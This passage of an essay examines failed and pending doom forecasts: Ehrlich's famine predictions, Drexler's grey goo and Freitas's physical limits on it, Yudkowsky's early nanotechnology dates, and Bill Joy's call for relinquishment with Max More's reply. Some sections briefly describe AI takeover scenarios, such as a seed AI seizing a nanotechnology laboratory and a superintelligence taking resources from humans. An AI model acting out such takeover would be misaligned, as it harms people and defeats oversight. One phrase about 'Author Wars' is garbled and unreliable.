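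Extropians had a practical reason to care about this, because they hoped to abolish ageing and people kept telling them that this would overpopulate the world. In an essay first written in 1996, More argues that Ehrlich's book taught people to fear population growth and that the fear could lead to laws that hold up life-saving research. He also thinks it would be wrong to let people die to make room, just as it would be wrong for a doctor to refuse to cure a child because the child might grow up to step on somebody's toes.

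His main argument is that, mathematically, the number of children people have affects population growth far more than how long they live. Imagine one country where people live to 40 and couples have five children, and another where they live to 90 and have four. If all the children grow up and have families of the same size, each generation is 2.5 times as large as the last in the first country and twice as large in the second. After ten generations, the first country's newest generation is about 9,500 times the size of its first, and the second's is only about 1,000 times. Longer lives mean that more generations are alive at once, but this can't do much more than double the second country's population.

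More is right about this case, but the argument gets weaker if people stop dying altogether. Suppose couples have 1.7 children, the average he gives for rich countries. Each generation is then 0.85 times the size of the last. If nobody dies, the total approaches

1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7

times the size of the first generation. So the population does stop growing, but only after it has become several times larger. That would take many generations, which leaves people plenty of time to adjust.

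More handles Ehrlich's record less carefully. He says Ehrlich predicted in a 1969 article that the oceans would be dead by 1979 and that American life expectancy would be 42 by 1980. These details seem to come from "Eco-Catastrophe!", which Author Wars' *Eco-Catastrophe!* lists as short fiction. More's own expectations haven't held up perfectly either. He cited United Nations projections that the population might peak as low as eight billion, with a middle case of 9.3 billion around 2040. The population has already passed eight billion, and the UN now expects it to peak at roughly ten billion in the 2080s.

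More (2024) returned to the subject in *Limits of Limits to Growth*, this time attacking the forecast in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). That report was written for the Club of Rome, a group worried about the strain people were putting on the planet. It used a computer model that linked population, food, industry, resources and pollution. When the model assumed that the world would carry on much as before, it projected a collapse before 2100. More argues that the report treated resources as a roughly fixed stock and made too little allowance for invention. He cites two mathematicians who found that changing three of the model's numbers by 10% each was enough to prevent the collapse in population.

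That is a serious problem for the model, but the collapse wasn't due until this century, so it is too early to call it a failed prediction. More's stronger evidence is that food per person and known resources have been rising, although the model projected that they would fall. He compares people who say that the forecast was right and only the dates were wrong to Harold Camping, a Californian preacher who kept postponing Judgment Day.

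One reader complained that More had ignored studies that support the model, and argued that modern farming depends on fertiliser made with natural gas, which won't last for ever. More's general answer to such worries is that people will find a substitute when gas becomes expensive. They probably will, but this is a prediction about future inventions, which past successes don't guarantee.

### Ehrlich's defence

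Ehrlich never accepted that events had refuted him. He argued that new crops and efforts prompted by the warnings had only delayed the disaster. This was consistent with what he wrote in 1968, that growing more food would only postpone it unless governments also controlled population. After he lost the bet, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor.

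Hunger was a real danger, and the plant breeders who reduced it were trying to prevent famine, so the case is partly an averted disaster rather than a false alarm. Dorling also credits Ehrlich's book with helping to make contraception more widely available. But Ehrlich had forecast that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anybody did, so he can't explain their survival by pointing to what people did.

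Ehrlich's own remedies were also quite different from the ones that worked. He wanted the United States to make population control a condition of food aid, and he suggested that West Pakistan might receive aid but East Pakistan might not. East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, has far more people than it had then and feeds them better. When an Indian official proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought America should have sent helicopters and surgical instruments to help, which he called "coercion in a good cause". India carried out more than six million sterilisations in 1976, many of them under duress, and hundreds or perhaps thousands of men died. The Breakthrough Institute says the country's population growth did not slow.

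The comparison with the falling man also holds only if the fall continues. Extra decades of food would have been little use if the population had kept doubling every 37 years. But births have fallen close to the level at which a population stops growing, so those decades may be most of what was needed.

Ehrlich had a better point about the environment. In the same reply, he said that the price of metals mattered less to him than the planet's declining ability to absorb the damage people do to it. Kallis, in *Why Malthus's Gospel of Growth Was, and Still Is, Wrong*, agrees that Ehrlich was wrong about famine but thinks environmental damage, such as climate change, is now the problem. Simon's mechanism works less well here. A mining company pays for its copper, but it can emit carbon dioxide for free unless a government charges it, so it faces no rising price that would make it stop.

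Food and metals were different because shortages of them developed gradually. A bad harvest or a jump in the price of copper hurt people, but it also let them see that something was wrong while there was still time to act. If one variety of wheat did badly, farmers could plant another the next year. After the poor harvest of 1965, India imported thousands of tons of the new wheat seed from Mexico, two years before Ehrlich's book came out.

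## Grey goo: the fear of runaway nanomachines

In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler warned that self-copying machines resembling tough bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Grey goo, as he first imagined it, would leave farmers and governments almost no time to respond, whereas a famine develops slowly enough for them to act. As in forecasts of AI doom, people would have built something they could not stop. People in and around the Extropian movement took the fear seriously long before the newspapers did.

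### A machine that builds itself

Chemists usually make things by mixing huge numbers of molecules and letting them bump into one another. Drexler wanted to use tiny mechanical arms to hold reactive molecules in place so that they bonded exactly where the designer wanted. He expected this approach, called molecular nanotechnology, to produce materials as strong as diamond, computers smaller than a cell, and machines that could repair the body from inside. The repair machines appealed to Extropians, who hoped to abolish ageing.

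Atoms are so small that an arm placing a million carbon atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build one gram of diamond. Drexler therefore needed an enormous number of arms, and one way to get them was to build a machine that could copy itself, which he called a replicator.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint his estimate of how fast it would work. The parts would come to fewer than 150 million atoms, but Drexler assumed a billion to be on the safe side. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, which is about as fast as a bacterium divides in good conditions. The copies would make copies too, so the number of machines would double every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings:

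2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

That is about 69 billion machines. If only the first machine did any copying, it would make 36 copies in the same time.

Together, the 69 billion replicators would weigh about a milligram, roughly as much as a grain of sand. If they kept doubling at the same rate, they would weigh a ton after about 18 hours and as much as all life on Earth after about 30. Drexler continued the calculation until the machines outweighed the planet, but pointed out that the bottle of chemicals in which his replicator floated would run out long before that. COMPUTE! (1987), a home-computing magazine, repeated the calculation but had the replicators build their offspring from "air or mud".

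Drexler thought that some replicators might survive outside a bottle of chemicals, and these were his grey goo. They need not be grey or gooey. He explained that the name was about value, since replicators able to wipe out all life might still be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass".

### Food, distance and heat

Fourteen years later, Robert Freitas tried to work out how fast replicators could consume the living world. He was a researcher at Zyvex, a company that hoped to build the kind of machines Drexler described. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, assumed that the machines would be made largely of carbon. Ordinary rock contains very little carbon or usable energy. Living things are about 23% carbon by weight and also supply fuel, so the machines would mostly consume plants, animals and microbes.

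They would need other elements too. The designs Freitas examined were between 3.65% and 7.98% sulphur, but the human body, which he used as a stand-in for living things, is only about 0.2% sulphur. A machine might have to consume 19 to 41 times its weight in living matter to collect enough. If that made copying 41 times slower, Drexler's replicator would need more than eleven hours to make its first copy, so after ten hours there would still be only one machine. A clever designer could probably use less sulphur, but any machine that consumes whatever it finds will run short of some element.

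The machines also need food within reach. Once those in the middle of a patch have eaten everything around them, only those at the edge can keep copying themselves. If the edge advances at a steady speed, the area eaten grows with the square of the time, which is much slower than repeated doubling. Freitas calculated that replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread around the world from a single place, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced places. A laboratory accident would presumably start in one place, so distance protects much better against an accident than against an attack.

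The strictest limit is waste heat. Freitas expected the machines to give off about 100 million joules for every kilogram they built, and he put the total mass of living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Multiplying the two gives roughly 5 × 10²³ joules. In his simplified model the Earth gets rid of this heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. A planet 4°C warmer would shed about 10¹⁶ extra watts, so the time needed is

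5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 19 months, which Freitas gives as roughly 20. He chose 4°C because he thought climatologists would notice a change of that size immediately.

Faster machines would make the planet hotter. If they replicated fast enough to heat its surface to the boiling point of water, their last doubling would take about twelve days. Heat alone wouldn't prevent the disaster, but it would make the machines easier to detect. Freitas concluded that people who kept watch could catch every version of the disaster he examined early enough to fight it. This assumes that people are watching and have defences ready, and that the machines are inefficient. If they gave off a thousandth as much heat, the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling anything, though Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

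Freitas thought grey goo was very unlikely to start by accident, because a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would take years of deliberate work to build. In the near term, he worried more about simpler machines that ate one uniform material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in roads.

The Extropian list discussed the paper within weeks. Finney (2000), a programmer and a regular on the list, thanked Freitas in *Freitas on Gray Goo* for "providing hard numbers" in a debate that had too often been about generalities. But he had several concerns about the paper, starting with its title.

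### Safeguards from the people who raised the alarm

The worry about self-copying machines predates Drexler. Freitas and Merkle trace it to a lecture the physicist Freeman Dyson gave in 1972. But nanotechnology enthusiasts did the most to develop it, and many of them had friends or admirers among the Extropians. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson calls him "one of my heroes". Yudkowsky expected Zyvex to share its inventions with "fellow transhumanists".

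These enthusiasts also proposed most of the early safeguards. Drexler had founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology, and its guidelines said that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in the natural environment. They also recommended encrypting a replicator's blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it and the machine could not evolve. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked with Freitas, favoured replicators that carried no blueprint and took their instructions from an outside computer, so that switching off the computer would stop them all at once.

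Freitas went further, calling for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that could forage and copy themselves, satellites to look for unexplained hot spots, and a research programme on defences. In their later book, Freitas and Merkle judged that such defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Ehrlich had blamed population growth itself for the famines he predicted, but Freitas and Merkle wanted the technology and thought they could make it safe.

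### From futurists to newspapers

The fear spread outside these circles after *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) named nanotechnology as one of three technologies that threatened to make humans an endangered species. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) credits the essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had been discussing for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, called for a halt to all nanotechnology research until scientists had dealt with the safety questions.

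Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a murderous swarm of tiny machines, brought the idea to a larger audience. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, a law review article, counts the novel as part of the debate and cites a sceptical review of Crichton's villains that Dyson wrote thirty years after his own warning.

In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was afraid of grey goo. He later wrote that he had never used the expression and didn't believe in robots that would devour the planet. By then the government had asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to look into nanotechnology as a whole. Their July 2004 report found no evidence in the scientific literature that anyone could make such robots. The academies were more concerned about whether loose nanoparticles might harm people's health.

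Part of the confusion came from the word "nanotechnology". Companies and governments mostly used it for research on fine particles, coatings and new materials, which had nothing to do with replicators. Somebody who read about grey goo in 2003 could easily have connected it with an ingredient in sunscreen. Drexler complained to Open Philanthropy (2015) that the word now often refers to fields substantially unrelated to his own.

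Drexler had meanwhile changed his mind about how to build things. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They argued that a free-living replicator is a bad way to make anything useful, because it has to carry its own computer and blueprint, find its own raw materials and break them down. A nanofactory would instead have rows of tiny machines bolted in place, like the tools in a car plant, with a supply of purified chemicals and a power cable. It could still make the parts for a second nanofactory, and the two could make parts for four, so production could grow as quickly as Drexler had hoped. But none of its machines could work outdoors.

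This was a better answer to the fear of an accident than Freitas's, because it removed the reason for building the dangerous machine. It did much less about people who wanted a weapon. Drexler still held that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators, although nobody could build one with the tools of 2004. Foresight Institute's announcement of the paper, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), called the fear overactive. Drexler (2004), who had given the public the idea eighteen years earlier, wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that the fear had hampered public debate and drawn attention away from serious issues, including strategic competition.

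### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

At nineteen, Yudkowsky was far more alarmed about nanotechnology than Drexler was. In January 1999, he defended a forecast on the Extropian list that the first uses of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive". He predicted that the researchers at Zyvex or the Foresight Institute would naively publish what they knew and that "someone will reduce the Earth to grey goo". He gave no date in that passage and said that nanotechnology might arrive at any time or not at all. Billy Brown, another list member, answered that people at Foresight had already thought hard about how to prevent this.

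Yudkowsky announced his web page *Staring Into the Singularity* to the list in 1996. In a passage he updated in 1999, he reported that Drexler then expected nanotechnology around 2013 and added that his own guess was "no later than 2010". He wanted superintelligence to come first because he was virtually certain that somebody would deliberately misuse nanotechnology.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) called nanotechnology "the technology most likely to wipe out the human race" and proposed to first build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and keep redesigning itself. He thought military use of nanotechnology was far more likely than grey goo, and more deadly. In case nanotechnology came first, he suggested putting survival stations in space. When he announced the plan to the Extropians on 1 January 2000, he gave 2010 as the target date.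 In the plan itself he worried that the real deadline might be closer to 2005, though he allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly.

In the same document, Yudkowsky made a small version of the argument that critics now use against him. About the fear that machines will take people's jobs, he wrote that "the doomsayers and slowsayers and Luddites always prove mistaken", because new jobs replace the old ones.

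Yudkowsky (1999) gave his most precise date in *The next 100 months*, in what he called his hoped-for timeline. In it, a seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. At nine in the morning it begins to rewrite itself, at ten it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in a basement, and by eleven self-copying assemblers are spreading through the atmosphere. The Singularity arrives at two in the afternoon, with "No time to panic." This was a hope, so it doesn't count as a failed forecast, but it shows how little he allowed for the limits that Freitas would calculate six months later. At the speed of the wind, the assemblers would have needed about a month to get around the world.

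### The dispute over his record

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used these forecasts to argue that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk any special weight. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) lists several predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident. The first was extinction from nanotechnology. He thought it especially relevant because Yudkowsky had been far more certain than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone, as he is now about AI. Another was a 2001 estimate by Yudkowsky's institute that its AI would exceed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

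Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to mid single digits of percent, which he called extremely high. He also admitted that he had picked his examples to make a point and that a complete survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky.

Some replies concerned Yudkowsky's age. On his website, he tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and one critic of the post compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel answered in a follow-up that few high-school students found an organisation and spend years of their working lives on it because of an essay. This seems right, since the race against nanotechnology was a large part of why Yudkowsky's institute opened in July 2000.

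A colleague of Yudkowsky's accepted that Yudkowsky had the timing wrong but defended the fear, arguing that if people could build almost anything out of atoms, some of them would build terrible weapons. The colleague also found it unclear whether Yudkowsky had called extinction virtually certain or only some misuse, a weaker claim that the colleague thought reasonable. The passage Garfinkel quoted allows the weaker reading. Yudkowsky's message of January 1999 is harder to read that way, because he said in it that someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo.

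Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. This isn't quite fair, because in a 2021 essay Yudkowsky made clear that he was the "certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had expected nanotechnological war before 2015. But he used the episode mainly to object to people who assume that everyone else shares their own youthful follies, and said little about whether it should cast doubt on his AI forecasts.

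The most useful exchange was about how to treat a thinker with good ideas and too much confidence. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that people who open up new subjects will always have mixed records. He suggested discounting their confidence, for instance by treating Yudkowsky's 90% as 45%, while still taking their ideas seriously. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, replied that the exact numbers can matter enormously. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it makes a difference in half of them, 5,000 times as many.

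Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to show how much weight the bad forecasts should carry, but he stood by the nanotechnology example. That example is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's dates and his certainty. It is much weaker evidence about whether his argument is sound, and no evidence about the other people who find that argument persuasive and never predicted death by nanotechnology.

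The old forecast also did harm. It exaggerated the danger from nanomachines, and that fear was one of his reasons for rushing towards superintelligence before he had thought about how to make it safe.

### Forecasts about a machine that nobody built

Nobody has built a free-living replicator or a nanofactory, and experts have never agreed on whether anybody could. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize, argued that the mechanical arms would be too thick to work in such small spaces and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that living cells already contain molecular machines that build other molecules to order. Cells show that some such machines are possible, but they work in water with a limited range of materials, which is very different from making diamond.

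The fear of nanotechnology outlasted the fear of grey goo. In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes how likely various dangers were to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 5% for superintelligent AI, and 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident, which would include grey goo. The poll was informal and the participants had chosen to attend a conference about disasters, so the numbers are not very reliable. But the gap between weapons and accidents is what one would expect if the participants had accepted Phoenix and Drexler's argument.

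A sceptic might point out that the participants were as worried about AI as about a technology that has not arrived. One could equally say they took AI seriously when few other people did. The survey asked about the period to 2100, so neither estimate has been proved wrong yet.

What the grey goo case refutes depends on which part of the forecast one has in mind. The chance of a disaster from a new technology is

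(chance that somebody builds it) × (chance of disaster if they do)

Suppose that in 1999 someone thought there was an 80% chance of molecular nanotechnology by 2010, and a 50% chance that it would then destroy the world. Their forecast of disaster would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. When 2010 passed without nanotechnology, the 80% looked much too high. The 50% might have been too high as well, but nobody could tell from events up to 2010, because the technology hadn't been built. Similarly, if an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse under a forty-ton lorry and only bicycles ever cross it, the bridge's survival doesn't prove the engineer wrong.

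Yudkowsky's guess of 2010, his expectation of nanotechnological war before 2015, and Drexler's guess of 2013 were all wrong. The claim that free-living replicators would be catastrophic if built is still untested. People did come to worry less about an accident, but that was because of Freitas's calculations and the design for a nanofactory, both of which came from studying how the machines would work. Critics can fairly cite grey goo against anyone who is sure when a technology will arrive, but it is much less useful against a warning about a technology that has already arrived, as advanced AI has.

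## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the Extropian reply

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published his warning in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He traced his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them, and the philosopher John Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but now someone he respected was telling him they might arrive fairly soon.

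### Three technologies that could copy themselves

Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. He worried that somebody would genetically engineer a plague and release it, by accident or on purpose. Nanotechnology might lead to grey goo, or to weapons that killed only people in one region or of one ancestry. Robots might outcompete us. Joy quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries in a completely free market to bid against one another for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live.

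Joy thought somebody would quite likely find a way to build Drexler's molecular machines within 20 years. By 2030, he expected computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which might make intelligent robots possible. That increase requires about 20 doublings in 30 years, or one every 18 months.

Joy thought these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they could copy themselves, so a single microbe or replicator could become billions, while a bomb explodes only once. A country needed rare materials and closely guarded information to build an atomic bomb, but Joy believed that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, so a small group or one angry person could cause a catastrophe. Companies were also developing the technologies for profit, which made dangerous research hard to separate from ordinary business.

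Joy rejected two other responses to the danger. Some people wanted to settle in space, but he objected that this would abandon almost everyone else and that the danger might follow the settlers. Drexler had suggested a shield of defensive nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the living world. Joy replied that the shield could attack the life it was meant to protect, as immune systems sometimes attack the body.

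The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment. People would stop developing technologies that were too dangerous and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Joy never listed exactly what they should give up. He thought golden rice, engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing, so he didn't want to end all genetic engineering. He accepted that enforcement would be difficult. Inspectors would have to check computer networks as well as laboratories, on a scale nobody had attempted, and people would lose some privacy. Scientists would need a code of ethics and the courage to report wrongdoing.

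Joy also drew on history, but he chose different cases from the ones critics of AI doom prefer. The treaties against biological and chemical weapons encouraged him, but he was discouraged by the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

### More's reply

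Max More replied to Joy in May 2000 in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). Eleven days later he issued a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), which named Kurzweil and Natasha Vita-More as allies.

More began by complaining that Joy hadn't read the people who had been thinking about these dangers for years. The complaint was partly fair, since Joy said little about most of the safeguards that nanotechnology enthusiasts had proposed. But More got parts of Joy's essay wrong. He said Moravec took part in the conversation that alarmed Joy, but it was Searle. He also said that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's idea of merging with machines, but Joy did, and doubted that a person copied into a machine would still be human.

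More's main practical objection was that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised enormous benefits and military power. Governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although everyone feared them and they were relatively easy to detect. The objection works well against Joy, because a ban needs the agreement only of the people able to break it, and Joy thought that almost anyone would soon be able to break this one.

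The Extropian reply works less well against a ban on advanced AI today, because companies train the most capable systems in huge data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. Joy and More both expected dangerous technologies to need much less equipment. They may still turn out to be right, since AI is getting smaller and more efficient, as Anders Sandberg said in the 2026 debate.

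More also argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because responsible people would give up the technology and leave it to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to develop it faster and work on defences at the same time.

He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because believers give up little and unbelievers might spend eternity in hell. He thought Joy made relinquishment look worthwhile by exaggerating its chance of success and ignoring its drawbacks. The comparison is a little unfair, because Joy wasn't relying on a tiny chance of an infinite loss. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving.

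More's real disagreement was about whether relinquishment would reduce the risk. Suppose the chance of extinction is 30% if nobody gives anything up, 5% under a worldwide agreement that everyone keeps, and 35% under one that only responsible countries keep. If *s* is the chance that everyone keeps the agreement, the risk of extinction with an agreement is

0.05 × *s* + 0.35 × (1 − *s*)

which is below 30% only if *s* is more than one in six. More thought the chance was practically zero, so for him an agreement would make extinction more likely. Somebody who put it at one in three would expect the agreement to lower the risk to 25%. The two of them could disagree completely about the policy while agreeing that the danger without it was 30%.

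More next turned to ageing. He said he worried about human extinction too, and saw it "happening everyday, one by one". He argued that people were so used to this "serial extinction" that they had stopped noticing how terrible it was, and that technologies Joy wanted to hold back might end it.

Delaying AI would do serious harm, which can be roughly compared with the danger. About 60 million people die each year, perhaps 40 million of them from causes linked to old age. If a ten-year delay in AI also delayed a cure for ageing by ten years, around 400 million people would die who might otherwise have lived, or 5% of the eight billion people alive. So if the delay reduced the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points, it would save more of the people alive today than it would let die, even without counting future generations. This assumes that advanced AI would cure ageing quickly.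 If it might not, waiting would do less harm.

Finally, More argued that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved our chances of survival, because he also valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits. He quoted Nietzsche in support. People can reasonably risk their own lives for such ideals, as explorers and test pilots do, but it is harder to justify risking the lives of billions of people who may not share them.

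### What More conceded

More took two of the three dangers seriously, nanotechnology and runaway AI. He called genetic engineering "an insignificant danger" compared with them. He wrote that runaway AI had received less attention than nanotechnology, perhaps because AI seemed to get further away with every step towards it. He pointed out that Extropians had already discussed unfriendly AI, but granted that they had to keep working on it. He wanted people to put more thought into limiting a runaway superintelligence and to develop "preventative measures against rogue AIs".

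His other suggestion was to merge with the machines. He borrowed a phrase from the software business, "embrace and extend", and argued that people who gradually absorbed each advance in computing would be less likely to face a separate and hostile intelligence. This works only if people can absorb the advances as fast as engineers make them. So far, AI has improved much faster than our ability to connect it to a brain.

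### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

Kurzweil was closer to Joy than his place in the press release suggests. Kurzweil (2000) says in *Promise and Peril* that he shared Joy's concerns and often defended him against people who thought the technologies Joy feared were impossible. He expected self-copying nanomachines to be at least one decade away, and probably more than two. But he rejected giving up whole fields of research. He argued that nanotechnology resulted from a general trend towards smaller devices, with thousands of teams working on it for different reasons, and that a ban would drive the work underground. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he called relinquishing technological progress "economic suicide".

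Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up only the dangerous designs within a field. His examples were the early safeguards against grey goo, including Ralph Merkle's replicators that carry no blueprint. Nanotechnologists could still do everything else. Although Kurzweil was on More's side of the argument, he also wanted considerable government involvement, with regulators overseeing the work and police using computers to watch for misuse.

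Max More accepted that such restrictions could reduce accidents, but expected less careful developers to ignore them. They also suit some technologies better than others. Kurzweil acknowledged that Merkle's design can't work for living cells, which carry their own instructions. It is also unclear what the equivalent would be for AI, because the same general ability to plan and solve problems makes it both useful and dangerous.

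Kurzweil was encouraged by how people had handled computer viruses, which also copy themselves. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences improved. He estimated the damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefit people got from computers, and he expected people to try much harder against anything that could kill them. They probably would, but antivirus companies learned mostly from past attacks, which only works if people are still able to learn after the first one. Even so, the idea of relying on defences has lasted. Mindplex reports that the 2026 debate included a proposal for a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against AI risks.

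### How More's case has changed

Several of More's arguments from 2000 reappear in his 2023 essay against AI doomerism. Cannon reports that More expected countries such as China and Russia to ignore a moratorium and perhaps use it to catch up, much as he had expected in 2000 that irresponsible developers would continue when others stopped. He still worried about delays to life extension. In 2000 he gave his objection to authoritarian control only one sentence and promised to return to it, but it had become one of his main points by the 2026 debate.

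Other arguments are new, such as More's warning that a moratorium could create a "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that developers are not yet allowed to use. Suppose the computing power a company can buy for a given sum doubles every two years. After a six-year pause, the company could buy eight times as much for the same sum, and its AI might improve in one sudden jump. This is a good objection to a pause that restricts AI training but lets chip makers carry on as usual. It has less force against Yudkowsky's proposal, which would track the chips and keep lowering the cap on their use.

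He also appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is worth more in surgery. A superintelligence might trade with humans for the same reason. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger party will trade rather than take what it wants. More added that even if humans had nothing worth trading, there would probably be many AIs with conflicting goals. That might stop any one AI from taking over, but it doesn't answer Moravec, whose robots priced humans out of existence by competing with each other.

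The argument from failed scares is new as well. In 2000 More placed Joy in a long line of people who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge, and mentioned the myths of Pandora, Babel and Icarus. But he didn't argue that because earlier forecasts of disaster had failed, Joy's probably would too. This is a little surprising, since the *Extropian Principles* had complained about doomsday predictions five years earlier.

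So More, who had mainly attacked the remedy, now also doubts the danger. He could reasonably say that AI risk got too little attention in 2000 and gets too much now. He was still cautious in the 2023 essay, where he opposed connecting powerful AI to potentially dangerous systems and preferred special-purpose AI to general AI. If developers acted on that preference, they would be practicing a fairly demanding form of fine-grained relinquishment.

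The most direct remedy More proposed in 2023 was legal liability. In a footnote to his essay, Joy had cited an objection to liability from David Forrest, a writer on nanotechnology regulation, who argued that no developer could ever pay for the destruction of the biosphere. Liability can make a company careful about harms it could afford to compensate, but it does much less to prevent a disaster that would leave nobody to sue.

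### A bad remedy doesn't disprove a danger

More's reply to Joy mostly criticised relinquishment, Joy's proposed remedy. He argued that it was impossible, would help the wrong people and would cause too many deaths. These objections could all be true even if Joy was right about the danger, and More agreed with part of what Joy said about it.

One of Joy's other critics, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, did dispute the danger. According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he argued that faster chips would not necessarily make machines smarter, let alone able to copy themselves. An argument of this kind could show that a warning is a false alarm. Dertouzos's logic was correct, but in AI, faster chips allowed researchers to train much larger neural networks, and the machines did get smarter.

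Dertouzos's better argument was that people still can't agree whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they are unlikely to judge correctly which technologies to give up before anyone has built them. This is a problem for relinquishment and also for anyone who is confident that a new technology will be safe.

### What became of the three fears

Joy's nanotechnology forecast was wrong about timing. The 20 years he had forecast ended in 2020, and nobody had built the machines. He had become interested in the subject again after hearing that individual molecules could work as parts of a circuit, which he wrongly expected to become enormously profitable within a decade. The cures that More hoped nanotechnology would bring haven't arrived either, so we can learn little from the case about whether the benefits would have outweighed the risks.

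Genetic engineering looks less insignificant now than it did to More. No engineered plague is known to have killed large numbers of people, although the origin of Covid-19 is still disputed. But in 2002 scientists in New York announced that they had made live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA ordered by mail. People on both sides of the AI debate still share Joy's worry about how little a lone attacker would need. Sandberg spoke in January 2026 about his own near miss with a bioweapon. Stellar Moments reports that Yudkowsky cited a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months, although that rate isn't a measurement.

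More was right about the benefits of genetic engineering, though. In 2023 British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease, and a broad ban in 2000 would probably have delayed it. Joy was so vague about what he wanted people to give up that it is hard to tell whether he would have banned that research.

Joy's date for intelligent robots is 2030, so it is too early to say whether he was wrong. Today's AI consists mostly of programs rather than robots, but it has come much closer to what he feared than nanotechnology has. Critics can fairly count his date for nanotechnology among the failed forecasts, but not his forecast for AI, which is the part most relevant to their argument.

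### Where people have tried relinquishment

More called worldwide relinquishment "a utopian fantasy", but people have given up dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. Joy's favourite example was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention extended to other countries. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years, as one would expect from More's argument about disarming the responsible. But the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and giving up biological ones did it no obvious harm.

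Biologists also tried something closer to Kurzweil's version in the 1970s. In an online discussion of AI safety, Thorsteinson points out that they voluntarily paused dangerous gene-splicing research for seven months before the Asilomar conference. They then resumed work under safety rules agreed at the conference. Thorsteinson doubts that a voluntary pause would work for AI, because there were relatively few gene-splicing laboratories then and they weren't competing for nearly as much money as AI companies now hope to make.

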